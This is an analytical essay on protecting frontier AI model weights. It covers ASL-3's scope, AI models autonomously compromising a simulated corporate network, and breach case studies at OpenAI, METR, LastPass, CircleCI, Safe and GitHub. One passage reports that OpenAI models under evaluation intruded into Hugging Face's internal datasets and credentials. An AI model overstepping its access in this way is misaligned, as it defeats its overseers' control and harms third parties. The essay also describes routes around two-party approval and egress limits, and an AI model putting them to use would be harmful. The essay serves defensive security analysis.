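The claim that ASL-3 protects against "most attackers" excludes some of the most worrying ones. It covers activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It doesn't cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on previously unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

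Anthropic excludes states on the grounds that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That makes sense for the danger ASL-3 addresses, which is amateurs using a model to build chemical or biological weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists hardly needs Claude for that. The reasoning is much weaker for a state that wants the weights to catch up in AI or to use the model for hacking.

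ASL-3 doesn't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, but it does cover an outside criminal who takes control of such an insider's laptop. As RAND noted, the criminal's activity looks much the same on the servers as a disloyal employee's. If Anthropic's controls can't reliably stop the employee, they probably can't reliably stop a criminal who has picked the right laptop, though two-party control hinders both. Under RAND's SL3, a company should be able to stop attacks by employees with access, so ASL-3 is less demanding on this point.

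There has been public disagreement about how many people fall into this category. In a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic ran Claude in many ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon and Google, and had just announced that Microsoft would also host it. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered it, the company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that held the weights, and a competent team could extract them.

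Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partners. When Habryka asked whether this held even against a cloud company's own executives, Clinton pointed to a May 14, 2025 change that had removed sophisticated insiders from the policy's scope. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky made the same point and also doubted the threat, because he thought these companies were unlikely to have teams dedicated to stealing from their partners.

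Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counted as an "insider". Habryka thought the word plainly meant Anthropic's own people, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had the relevant access, and that Anthropic's reading would extend it to 2,000 or 3,000 people. Karnofsky replied that people at partner companies would be a minority of those covered, and he didn't believe thousands of them had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy's definition covered people with access to systems that process the weights, a much larger group than people authorized to use the weights themselves.

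Habryka's reading of the text seems better, since it lists "internal employees" as the group in question. But the practical risk may be small. Habryka guessed about a 6 percent chance that any of the three cloud companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording. The February 2026 report kept the definition of a sophisticated insider and still didn't specify whether a cloud company's staff could be one.

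For the security of researchers' laptops, the number of people with access to systems that process weights matters more than the breach of policy. Each of them presumably works on a computer, and an attacker who controls it starts much closer to the weights than one who controls a random employee's. A company could closely monitor or lock down 75 such computers, but if there were 2,500, some of them at other companies, it would again have to protect a large fleet.

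### Cheaper movement inside a network

All of these barriers depend on the path from a laptop to the weights requiring slow, skilled work, so that few groups can do it and defenders have time to respond. AI is reducing the time and skill this work takes.

The best public evidence is from the UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. The institute's new network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way through. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

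Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

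This could be a large change on RAND's scale. SL1 assumes an amateur attacker with $1,000 to spend, and a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about a sixth of that. ASL-3 has a similar weakness. It excludes a "small number (~10)" of non-state groups that can develop new kinds of attack, but the number of such groups will not stay small if a model can supply that skill.

But the conditions of the test favored the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a customer using the public version would have a much harder time. Nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the model a head start. In the AI Security Institute's networks, the attacker generally starts with some access, so they are a fair model of what happens after a laptop is compromised but provide no evidence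 of how often that occurs.

The simulation's lack of defenders probably matters most, because a failed run there used up only time and computing. If a real lab is much harder than Zero Energy and only one run in twenty succeeds, an attacker paying $168 a run would expect to spend about $3,400 for a success, which is still very cheap. But the attacker would also expect to fail nineteen times first, on a network where people are watching for such attacks, and a single alarm could end their access to the laptop they started from.

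Safeguards give less lasting protection, because people who download a model's weights can train the refusals away. The institute found that in 2025 the best open models trailed frontier models by six to ten months in hacking ability, and that the gap had since narrowed. It warned that these findings don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. If they do, attackers could have this skill without safeguards some time in 2027.

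There is also some evidence that the model's ability to find flaws has a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the same model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the challenges labeled hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, elite. If a lab made the boundary around its weights as hard to break as the elite challenges, it might hold out for a while, but it would be unwise to count on years, given how briefly Zero Energy lasted.

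Labs can use the same models to attack their own systems, and usually get them first. Anthropic has begun using unreleased models to search for ways out of the isolated environments in which it tests them, according to eSecurity Planet. A lab can let such a model attack its network for months before outsiders have anything as good, but it keeps that advantage only if it keeps up with repairing the flaws the model finds.

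Of all the barriers, the egress limit should lose the least effectiveness as attackers become more skilled. A more skilled intruder can reach the weights faster, but to get them out in days rather than months, they would still have to defeat or bypass the limit. Some of Anthropic's controls did have bypasses, according to its 2025 report, which put "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" first on its list of further work.

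## The case that other entry points matter more

On one view, focusing on laptops misjudges where the risk lies. A company could lock down every researcher's machine and still lose its secrets through an automated build job, a rented server that its security team didn't know about, a business partner, or an employee who steals them. Employee devices were only one of the four entry points on Anthropic's list of attack vectors. RAND's observation that separate kinds of attack can each lead to the weights also supports this view, as do a handful of public incidents. In two of them, a model's weights ended up on the public internet, apparently without a break-in.

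### An app-signing pipeline

Build pipelines run unattended, so nobody is watching when they install outside software. On March 31, 2026, hackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected updates to Axios, a popular JavaScript library that programs use to send requests to web servers. The same day, an automated job that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran an infected version. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

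OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on April 10, reports that the job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate for Mac software and to the material the company uses for notarization, a check by Apple that an app must pass before macOS will open it by default. These covered ChatGPT's desktop app, two versions of Codex and the Atlas browser. Anyone who stole the certificate could have signed a malicious program to make it look like one of these products. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

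OpenAI thought the attackers had probably failed to take the certificate. It based this mostly on when the malicious code ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It also cited unspecified "other mitigating factors." If the timing protected the certificate, OpenAI was partly lucky, since nothing in its account suggests that anyone had ordered the steps to prevent such an attack.

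The company treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, checked its past notarizations for any it didn't recognize, and worked with Apple to block new ones under the old certificate. A fake app would then fail to open unless the user overrode a warning. OpenAI put off fully revoking the certificate until May 8 because doing so immediately could have stopped customers from installing the genuine apps.

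OpenAI blamed the incident on a misconfiguration. The job identified a component by a label that can be moved to different code, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. The infected versions were available for only about three hours, according to CPO Magazine, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, about a later incident, says the company began adopting such waiting periods faster after the Axios incident.

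The three-hour window helps to explain why a pipeline is such a likely victim. If a machine installs fresh packages at random times, at an average rate of *r* per hour, its chance of doing so at least once in a window of *t* hours is

P(at least one install) = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

A pipeline that installs packages ten times a day would have a 71 percent chance of picking up the infected version in three hours. A researcher who does it once a week would have a chance of about 1.8 percent. But a company with 3,000 such researchers, all using the library, should expect about 50 infected laptops. The pipeline is far more exposed than any one laptop, while the laptops as a group are more or less certain to be hit too. (OpenAI's account of the Axios incident mentions no infected laptops, and many of its researchers may have had no use for a JavaScript library.)

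The incident is good evidence that an attacker can get something valuable from a pipeline without touching an employee's machine, but much weaker evidence about weight theft. The people at risk were OpenAI's customers, who might have installed a fake app, and OpenAI hasn't suggested that the signing job had any route to a model.

### Exposed servers and test environments

Outsiders hold some of a lab's secrets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has access to unreleased models and to versions without their usual safeguards, and it sometimes learns how a company trains its models or when it plans to release them. An attacker might reasonably prefer to target METR rather than the lab. METR described two incidents from the spring of 2026 that it regarded as near misses.

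In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents through a web app on a personal rented server. The researcher had meant the app to be reachable from the internet, but only behind a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written code turned the login off without warning and left the server open for several days. An attacker took a key to METR's account for publicly available models and used it for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, though the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

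That is nearly $29,000 a day. METR didn't notice partly because its evaluations use models very heavily and often produce strange errors, so neither looked unusual. The credits were also free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on the key. The earlier arithmetic about slow theft assumed that a company has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing. At that rate, a thief has about a one in three chance of going unnoticed for three weeks. At 20 percent a day, the chance is below 1 percent. METR's experience fits the 5 percent assumption better, though a large lab presumably watches its weights more carefully than METR watched a free key.

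METR separates its information by sensitivity, and the researcher had no access to its sensitive data, so there was little else for the attacker to find. METR believes it lost only the one key. The incident is as much a reason to build internal barriers as it is to worry about personal servers.

In the May incident, which did not involve an employee's server, hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. A tip had alerted METR to the hackers, who were apparently after money and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. A bug in this feature could have let an outsider read unpublished results, including sensitive models' results that METR had put in the database by mistake.

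METR took nearly all its public services offline after the tip, but restored the faulty one a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug to METR, which paid them a bounty. The hackers had interacted with the feature in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR now runs its public applications in an environment isolated from its internal systems, so a similar mistake shouldn't expose anything private.

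Test environments are another possible entry point. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reports in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder reached some of its internal datasets and several service credentials in July. The company says it found no tampering with its public models or published software. The intruder was a group of OpenAI models under evaluation. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites reporting that OpenAI realized this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion publicly.

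### People who already have access

An employee with legitimate access can skip most of the work that an outside attacker has to do. The best-documented case at a company that builds frontier AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to trial evidence summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

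The documents described Google's specialized AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the trade secrets in the case were model weights. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and set up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

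An egress limit would have done as little to protect these documents as to protect source code. Two thousand pages of plain text are about 6 megabytes, which could be copied in 15 hours even under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, and Ding spread his copying over most of a year.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the others stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to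 pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case is therefore evidence about theft by an employee with a business plan, not about state espionage. It may be more worrying for that reason, since a careful spy with the same access would presumably have done better. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about eleven months. Google detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but the documents had already left the company.

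A more recent case is still only an accusation. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that an engineer at the company hid a recorder in an executive conference room where he was not authorized to attend meetings. Staff found it on September 30, about two days after it was installed. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

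ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the former OpenAI worker was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him, but did not say what he wanted the recordings for. His lawyers, arguing against detention, said he had booked family travel to Saudi Arabia before the alleged bugging and always meant to return. The court released him, and prosecutors now want him back in custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

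If the allegations are true, tighter control of the engineer's laptop might have stopped the uploads. It would not have stopped the recorder, and it would have done little to stop someone from photographing a screen. Executives' conversations and photographs of documents can't contain a model's weights, but they can reveal much of the know-how behind it.

Weights have also leaked after companies shared them with outsiders. In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral leaked. Volkov and colleagues cite reporting that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee at one of them released it. Meta had planned to share its LLaMA model gradually with researchers and partners, but somebody posted it on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. Volkov and colleagues mention speculation that such a leak might be deliberate,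 allowing a company to release a model without taking responsibility for it.

No attacker had to get past two-party control or an egress limit in either case, because the recipients already had the files. The models were also small by current standards. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral's would take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A company that keeps a multi-terabyte model on its own servers and sends nobody a copy doesn't run the same risk. The leaks suggest that each organization with a copy needs defenses about as good as the owner's, including on its employees' machines.

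### How far "workstation" and "elsewhere" can be separated

Leaving out the unproven accusations against OpenAI's engineer, there are seven cases:

| Case | Where it began | One person's choice or credential behind it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios at OpenAI | App-signing pipeline | Hijacked account of a developer outside OpenAI | Probably none, though the certificate was at risk |
| METR, March 2026 | Personal rented server | A researcher put METR's key there | About $600,000 of model usage |
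| METR, May 2026 | Public website | None reported | None that METR could find |
| Ding at Google | An employee's own access | Ding's | Over 2,000 pages of trade secrets |
| Mistral | A business partner | An employee of the partner | Model weights |
| LLaMA | An early recipient | Whoever posted the model | Model weights |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's test environment | None reported | Some internal datasets and credentials |

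None of the seven incidents is known to have begun with malware on a lab researcher's laptop. If "workstation" means only the physical machine, all seven support the case that other entry points matter more. But five of them depended on something one person did or on what one person's account could open, so the case is much weaker if "workstation" includes everything a researcher can access and carry around.

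Ding presumably copied the files on a work computer, since they came from Google's internal network. Software on that computer or monitoring on the network could have flagged a long series of uploads to a personal account. METR's researcher moved a company key to a machine the company didn't manage. METR's response to the theft included wiping the researcher's laptop and writing clearer rules about putting its credentials on outside machines. The attack on OpenAI's pipeline depended on control of an account belonging to a developer at the other end of the supply chain. If the hijackers got into that account through the developer's computer, the attack started at a workstation, but OpenAI had no power to protect it.

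One attack can also compromise both laptops and pipelines through the same poisoned package, as Shai-Hulud 2 did, so a company may find that both are weak points.

Public cases are also an unreliable guide to the risk. OpenAI had to tell customers about the certificate because they needed to update their apps, criminal trials are public, and anyone can download a leaked model. A lab that finds malicious software on a researcher's laptop and removes it before it does any harm has much less reason to tell anyone. A competent thief of weights would also try to leave no evidence. The absence of laptops from this list is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe, especially as these are the best cases for the opposing view.

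The choice between entry points matters less if they share a later step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laptop route gives a 1.5 percent chance of theft each year, and that pipelines, outside servers, insiders and test environments each give 1 percent. If the five are independent, the total is

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − 0.015) × (1 − 0.01)^4 ≈ 5.4%

Making laptops perfectly secure would reduce this to 3.9 percent. Halving the risk on all five routes would reduce it to 2.7 percent. A company might manage that by giving each credential fewer permissions and a shorter life, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, whichever route the thief used. METR made both changes after its incidents.

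Insiders are the hardest risk to include in such a plan. A shorter-lived credential would hardly have slowed Ding, who could log in again whenever he liked. Narrower permissions might have helped, but only with documents his job didn't require. If the 1 percent risk from insiders stayed the same while the other four risks halved, the total would be about 3.2 percent, with insiders accounting for nearly a third.

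## What one compromised machine gave attackers at software firms

People who call workstations the weakest link disagree with people who trust the barriers behind them mostly about *q*, the chance that one compromised machine leads to the weights. Software firms offer the best public evidence on how far an attacker gets from one machine, because several have traced an intrusion step by step from an employee's computer. Like AI researchers, their engineers run a lot of outside software on machines that hold logins to guarded systems. The main difference is that none of these firms was guarding a single file of several terabytes.

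Attackers have long targeted developers' machines. In December 2009, Google discovered the intrusion known as Operation Aurora. The New York Times later reported that it began when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message. The intruders went on to reach the computers of important developers at Google's headquarters, and then a code repository those developers used. In early 2013, engineers at Facebook and Apple visited a hacked website for mobile developers, which infected their laptops through a previously unknown flaw in Java, a common software platform. Facebook said its infected laptops were fully updated and running antivirus software. It found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data, and Apple found no evidence that any data had left the company.

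### Engineers with the keys

LastPass keeps its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022, an attacker got into a LastPass developer's computer and copied source code and technical information. LastPass thought it had contained the intrusion, but the attacker used what they had learned to start a second one, which lasted from August 12 to October 26, according to SecurityWeek.

The second target was a cloud storage service. LastPass's own data centers were well defended, so the attacker picked out one of the four engineers who had the keys to decrypt the cloud storage, Computer Weekly reported. The attacker used a security flaw in a media program on the engineer's home computer to install software that recorded keystrokes. According to TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer*, after the engineer had passed the second identity check, the software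 captured the master password to the engineer's corporate vault, which contained the keys.

The attacker copied backups of customer data and encrypted customer vaults, Dark Reading (2023) reported. LastPass found out when Amazon's monitoring service flagged an attempt to misuse cloud permissions, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked*. The vaults were encrypted with their owners' master passwords, which LastPass didn't have, so the attacker couldn't read them directly. But anyone with a copy can keep guessing weak master passwords for years. In 2025, US federal agents linked a $150 million cryptocurrency theft to the breach.

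Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The data center defenses seem to have worked, since the attacker avoided them. LastPass had also limited the keys to four people, which the earlier arithmetic on two-party control supports. But that arithmetic is based on the assumption that each person's risk stays the same when the group shrinks, and an attacker who knows who those people are can concentrate on them.

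In the earlier example, an attacker who needed only one of 50 eligible accounts had a 64 percent chance of getting it. Cutting the group to four brings this down to 8 percent. If the attacker then targets those four and raises each person's risk from 2 to 20 percent, the chance is

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%

and most of the benefit has gone. Requiring two of the four to take part would bring it down to 18 percent. LastPass had a small group but, as far as its account shows, no second person in the way.

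CircleCI runs build pipelines for other companies and holds the credentials those pipelines need. According to the detailed report it published in January 2023, malware infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022, and the antivirus software missed it. The attacker stole the token for a session that had already passed two-factor authentication and used it to impersonate the engineer from another computer. Because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, the attacker could reach databases that held customers' keys and tokens. The attacker did reconnaissance on December 19 and copied data on December 22.

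CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the attacker took the encryption keys from a running program. This is a worrying precedent for model weights, because a server normally has to hold them in readable form while it runs the model. Encrypting stored weights does little to stop someone who can inspect the running system.

A customer reported suspicious activity on December 29, and by January 4 CircleCI had traced it to the laptop. The company asked all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told the company about intruders in their own systems. The real number may be higher, since a customer would have to notice the intrusion and connect it to CircleCI.

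### From one developer to a product's users

At 3CX, which makes business phone software, the first infected machine was an employee's personal computer. In 2022 the employee installed a program for trading financial products. The program's maker had retired it in 2020 but left it on the company website, where attackers had tampered with it. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the attackers stole the employee's company login and entered 3CX's network through its VPN two days after the infection. They then reached the build systems for both the Windows and Mac versions of the phone app. In March 2023, 3CX released infected versions of the app with its own digital signature.

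Mandiant said it had never seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another, and it linked the attackers to North Korea. 3CX claimed about 600,000 business customers, but the attackers seem to have targeted very few of them. Kaspersky, another security firm, found their more capable second program on fewer than ten machines and noted that the attackers were interested in cryptocurrency companies. Customers' security software began to flag the phone app in late March. By then, the attackers had been at work for nearly three months or longer.

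The most expensive case began with a developer at Safe, whose software lets several people control a cryptocurrency wallet together. On February 4, 2025, the developer, one of very few with access to the live systems, ran an outside project that contained malicious software. According to Safe's preliminary report, written with Mandiant's help, the attackers stole session tokens for the company's cloud account. The tokens expired every 12 hours, and the attackers timed their activity to match the developer's working day. On February 19, they altered the code of Safe's website.

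Two days later, staff at the exchange Bybit used the site to approve what looked like a routine transfer. They actually approved a change that gave control of the wallet to the attackers, who took about $1.5 billion. Within minutes, the attackers had restored the site's original code. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit's wallet required several people to approve each transfer, a safeguard much like two-party control, and it failed. Suppose an attacker can fool any one approver 30 percent of the time. The attacker would fool three approvers 0.3^3, or about 2.7 percent, of the time if they check the request independently, but close to 30 percent of the time if they all rely on the same altered page. AI companies that require a second person's approval for access to weights face a similar problem. The approver needs to see the request on a system that neither the requester's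 compromised laptop nor, ideally, any single developer can change.

The Safe case is also evidence about sabotage. The attackers needed only a small change to the right code at the right time, and they didn't need to stay long. Because they copied nothing large, an egress limit would not have stopped them.

### The TanStack attack and its victims

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of free libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the operation took six minutes. The attackers got in through weaknesses in TanStack's build pipeline and did not need access to a developer's laptop. Because they used the project's real release system, the malicious versions looked authentic to anyone who checked where they came from. Installing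 a tampered version ran code that stole credentials from the machine.

The attack was part of a campaign that police and researchers attribute to TeamPCP, a data-theft and extortion group. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, dates the group's rise to late 2025 and links it to Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that adds malicious code to developers' projects. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described the group to Krebs as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" more than a structured crew. In May, after the code for a third version of Shai-Hulud appeared online, the group offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with it. Australian police charged two alleged members in August.

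Krebs quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of how the campaign kept going. The group plants malicious code in a tool that developers use. Some of the infected developers write other tools, and their stolen credentials let the group infect those tools too. A simple formula shows when this sustains itself. Let *m* be the number of machines that an infected tool reaches, *f* the share of those whose users can release another tool, and *s* the chance that the group succeeds in releasing an infected version from such a machine. Each infected tool then leads on average to

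*R* = *m* × *f* × *s*

further infected tools. If one tool reaches 2,000 machines, one user in 500 can release another tool, and half of those attempts succeed, *R* is 2 and the campaign doubles at every step. If software makers required a second person to approve releases, and this stopped three-quarters of the successful attempts, *R* would fall to 0.5 and the campaign would die out. (All these numbers are invented, and a real campaign also slows down as defenders notice it.)

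The real chain included Nx, a company that makes tools for managing large codebases. Nx had already been attacked in August 2025, when attackers used AI tools on victims' machines. According to Nx's own account in *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), a contributor working on an outside project installed an infected TanStack package 77 minutes after the attackers published it. Within 74 seconds, the malicious code had stolen and used a token for GitHub, where Nx keeps its code.

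Hsu lists four factors and thinks that removing any one would have broken the chain:

- TanStack's release system had a flaw that let the attackers publish.
- The outside project had a rule against installing packages less than seven days old, but it used a version of the package manager that didn't support the rule and ignored it without warning.
- Any program running on the contributor's machine could obtain the GitHub token. Nx's staff normally kept such tokens in a password manager, but the company had no way to check that everyone did.
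- Any core contributor could release Nx Console, the company's extension for a popular code editor, without a second person's approval. Nx had already fixed this for its main product.

Security teams can learn the most from the second factor. Someone had specified the right protection in the project's settings, but it had no effect. An auditor who read those settings would have concluded that the project was safe.

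On May 18, a week after the theft, the attackers released an infected version of Nx Console. A maintainer happened to read an automatic email about the release, realized that nobody had planned one, and removed the infected version from Microsoft's marketplace about 18 minutes after it appeared. It stayed about twice as long on a smaller marketplace, which sends no such emails. Nx's logs had contained records of the attackers' activity all week, but nobody was monitoring the logs.

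Those 18 minutes were enough to infect a GitHub employee's device. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) reports that the company detected and contained the compromise the same day, and that the attackers' claim to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories was "directionally consistent" with its findings. The update attributes the compromise to a tampered editor extension without naming it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub later confirmed the extension was Nx Console, and Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reported that Nx's chief executive also confirmed this. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) describes the stolen material as proprietary source code and internal configuration data.

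GitHub responded much faster than most firms in this section, but the attackers had already copied the code. If they had a full twelve hours, they copied more than five repositories a minute. An employee is unlikely to need to do that, so limiting how fast one account can copy repositories might have protected most of them. GitHub hasn't said which credential the attackers used or why one employee's device could reach so many repositories.

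GitHub had replaced its most important secrets by the day after it detected the compromise, and it later replaced the key it uses to sign a version of its software that customers run themselves. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories, but a few of its internal repositories contained information from customers, such as parts of conversations with support staff.

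The same attack reached Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, through its build servers. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malicious code was running there within about a minute of the first infected release. That fits the earlier estimate that a busy pipeline is far more exposed than any one laptop. Grafana Labs noticed the attack and replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. The attackers used it to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

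Grafana Labs and GitHub had similar losses, although the attackers started from a server at one and an employee's device at the other. The access that the stolen credential gave mattered more than where it came from. Neither the company nor Mandiant found any sign that the attackers had altered code, but staff carried out 2,300 reviews to check for unauthorized changes in one critical repository alone. OpenAI and Mistral AI were also among the victims.

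### Credentials that outlast the infection

CrowdSec, a French security company, took almost four months to discover that an attacker had copied about 170 of its private GitHub repositories. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) describes how the TanStack attack compromised the laptop of an employee who was about to leave. CrowdSec let him keep his GitHub access after he left so he could finish some work, and on May 22 an attacker used a token from his account to copy the repositories. CrowdSec removed the account three days later without knowing about the theft. It learned of the theft on September 16, after the code appeared on an online forum.

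The damage was limited because CrowdSec had already removed the employee's other access, including to its cloud systems. The copied code contained one credential that still worked, but it could only send messages to a single notification channel. Someone tried it in August and gained no further access. The code also revealed some of the thresholds CrowdSec uses to decide which internet addresses to block, though the company can change these.

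TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) draws a broader lesson from the failure to close one account on time: disabling someone's corporate login doesn't necessarily disable the developer tokens they have created. A token copied weeks earlier may still work even after a company has checked that a laptop is clean, taken it back and closed its owner's main account.

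A case from October 2026 had a longer delay. Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reported that someone had used a developer's GitHub account to replace the official downloads of a tool from OVHcloud, a cloud company, with a program that steals secrets. Researchers traced the account's compromise to March, about seven months earlier.

Because of such delays, a company that removes malicious software from a workstation within a day may still not have stopped the attack, since the attacker may have needed only 74 seconds. Nx also noticed signs that the token had changed hands. The attacker returned after several quiet days with different tools, and Hsu suggests that someone may have sold the credential or that a second person had taken over. Someone who infects a laptop in a mass attack can sell the access to a buyer interested in AI, even if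 they have no such interest themselves.

### What recurs

| Firm | Whose machine | Credential | What the attacker reached | Time to detection | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass, 2022 | An engineer's home computer | Master password to a company vault | Backups of customer data and encrypted vaults | Up to 75 days | Encryption with customers' own passwords |
| CircleCI, 2022–23 | An engineer's laptop | Logged-in session | Customers' stored keys and tokens | 13 days | Customers replaced their secrets |
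| 3CX, 2022–23 | An employee's personal computer | Company login | Build systems for its Windows and Mac apps | Nearly three months or more | Customers' security software; few intended targets |
| Safe, 2025 | A developer's computer | Cloud session tokens | Its live website, and through it $1.5 billion of Bybit's funds | 17 days | Very little |
| Nx, 2026 | A contributor's computer | GitHub token | The ability to release an editor extension | 7 days | A maintainer who read a routine email |
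| GitHub, 2026 | An employee's device | Not disclosed | About 3,800 internal repositories | Same day | Customers' repositories were apparently out of reach |
| CrowdSec, 2026 | A former employee's laptop | GitHub token | About 170 private repositories | 117 days | Earlier removal of his other access |

The attackers mostly used permissions that someone already had. The CircleCI engineer could create production tokens, the LastPass engineer could open the vault, and any core contributor at Nx could release the extension. Breaking into servers by technical skill alone played a smaller part, although 3CX's attackers had to work their way through the network. A lab that gives many researchers broad access is therefore more exposed than one that doesn't, but it can reduce that exposure by removing permissions, which is quicker than finding every flaw in its software.

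Two-factor authentication did not stop the attackers in at least three of the cases. At LastPass, CircleCI and Safe, they waited until the real user had logged in and then stole the password or session. Anthropic's rules on approved devices and locations are meant to address this weakness, and would probably have stopped the attackers at CircleCI and 3CX from using stolen logins on their own computers.

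The firms also lacked full control over several of the machines. LastPass's engineer was at home, 3CX's employee used a personal computer, CrowdSec's employee had left the company, and Nx's contributor was working on someone else's project. A firm that counted only its managed laptops would have underestimated *N*, the number of machines that can lead an attacker to something valuable.

Most of the firms had help in finding out. Amazon's monitoring alerted LastPass, a customer alerted CircleCI, and customers' security software exposed the attack on 3CX. Bybit's missing money revealed the compromise at Safe. The median time to detection in the table is 17 days, although the firms' accounts don't all start the clock at the same point. Under the 5 percent daily chance of detection used earlier for a slow theft of weights, the median would be

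log(0.5) / log(0.95) ≈ 13.5 days

so that invented figure looks about right for an ordinary software firm, if perhaps slightly generous.

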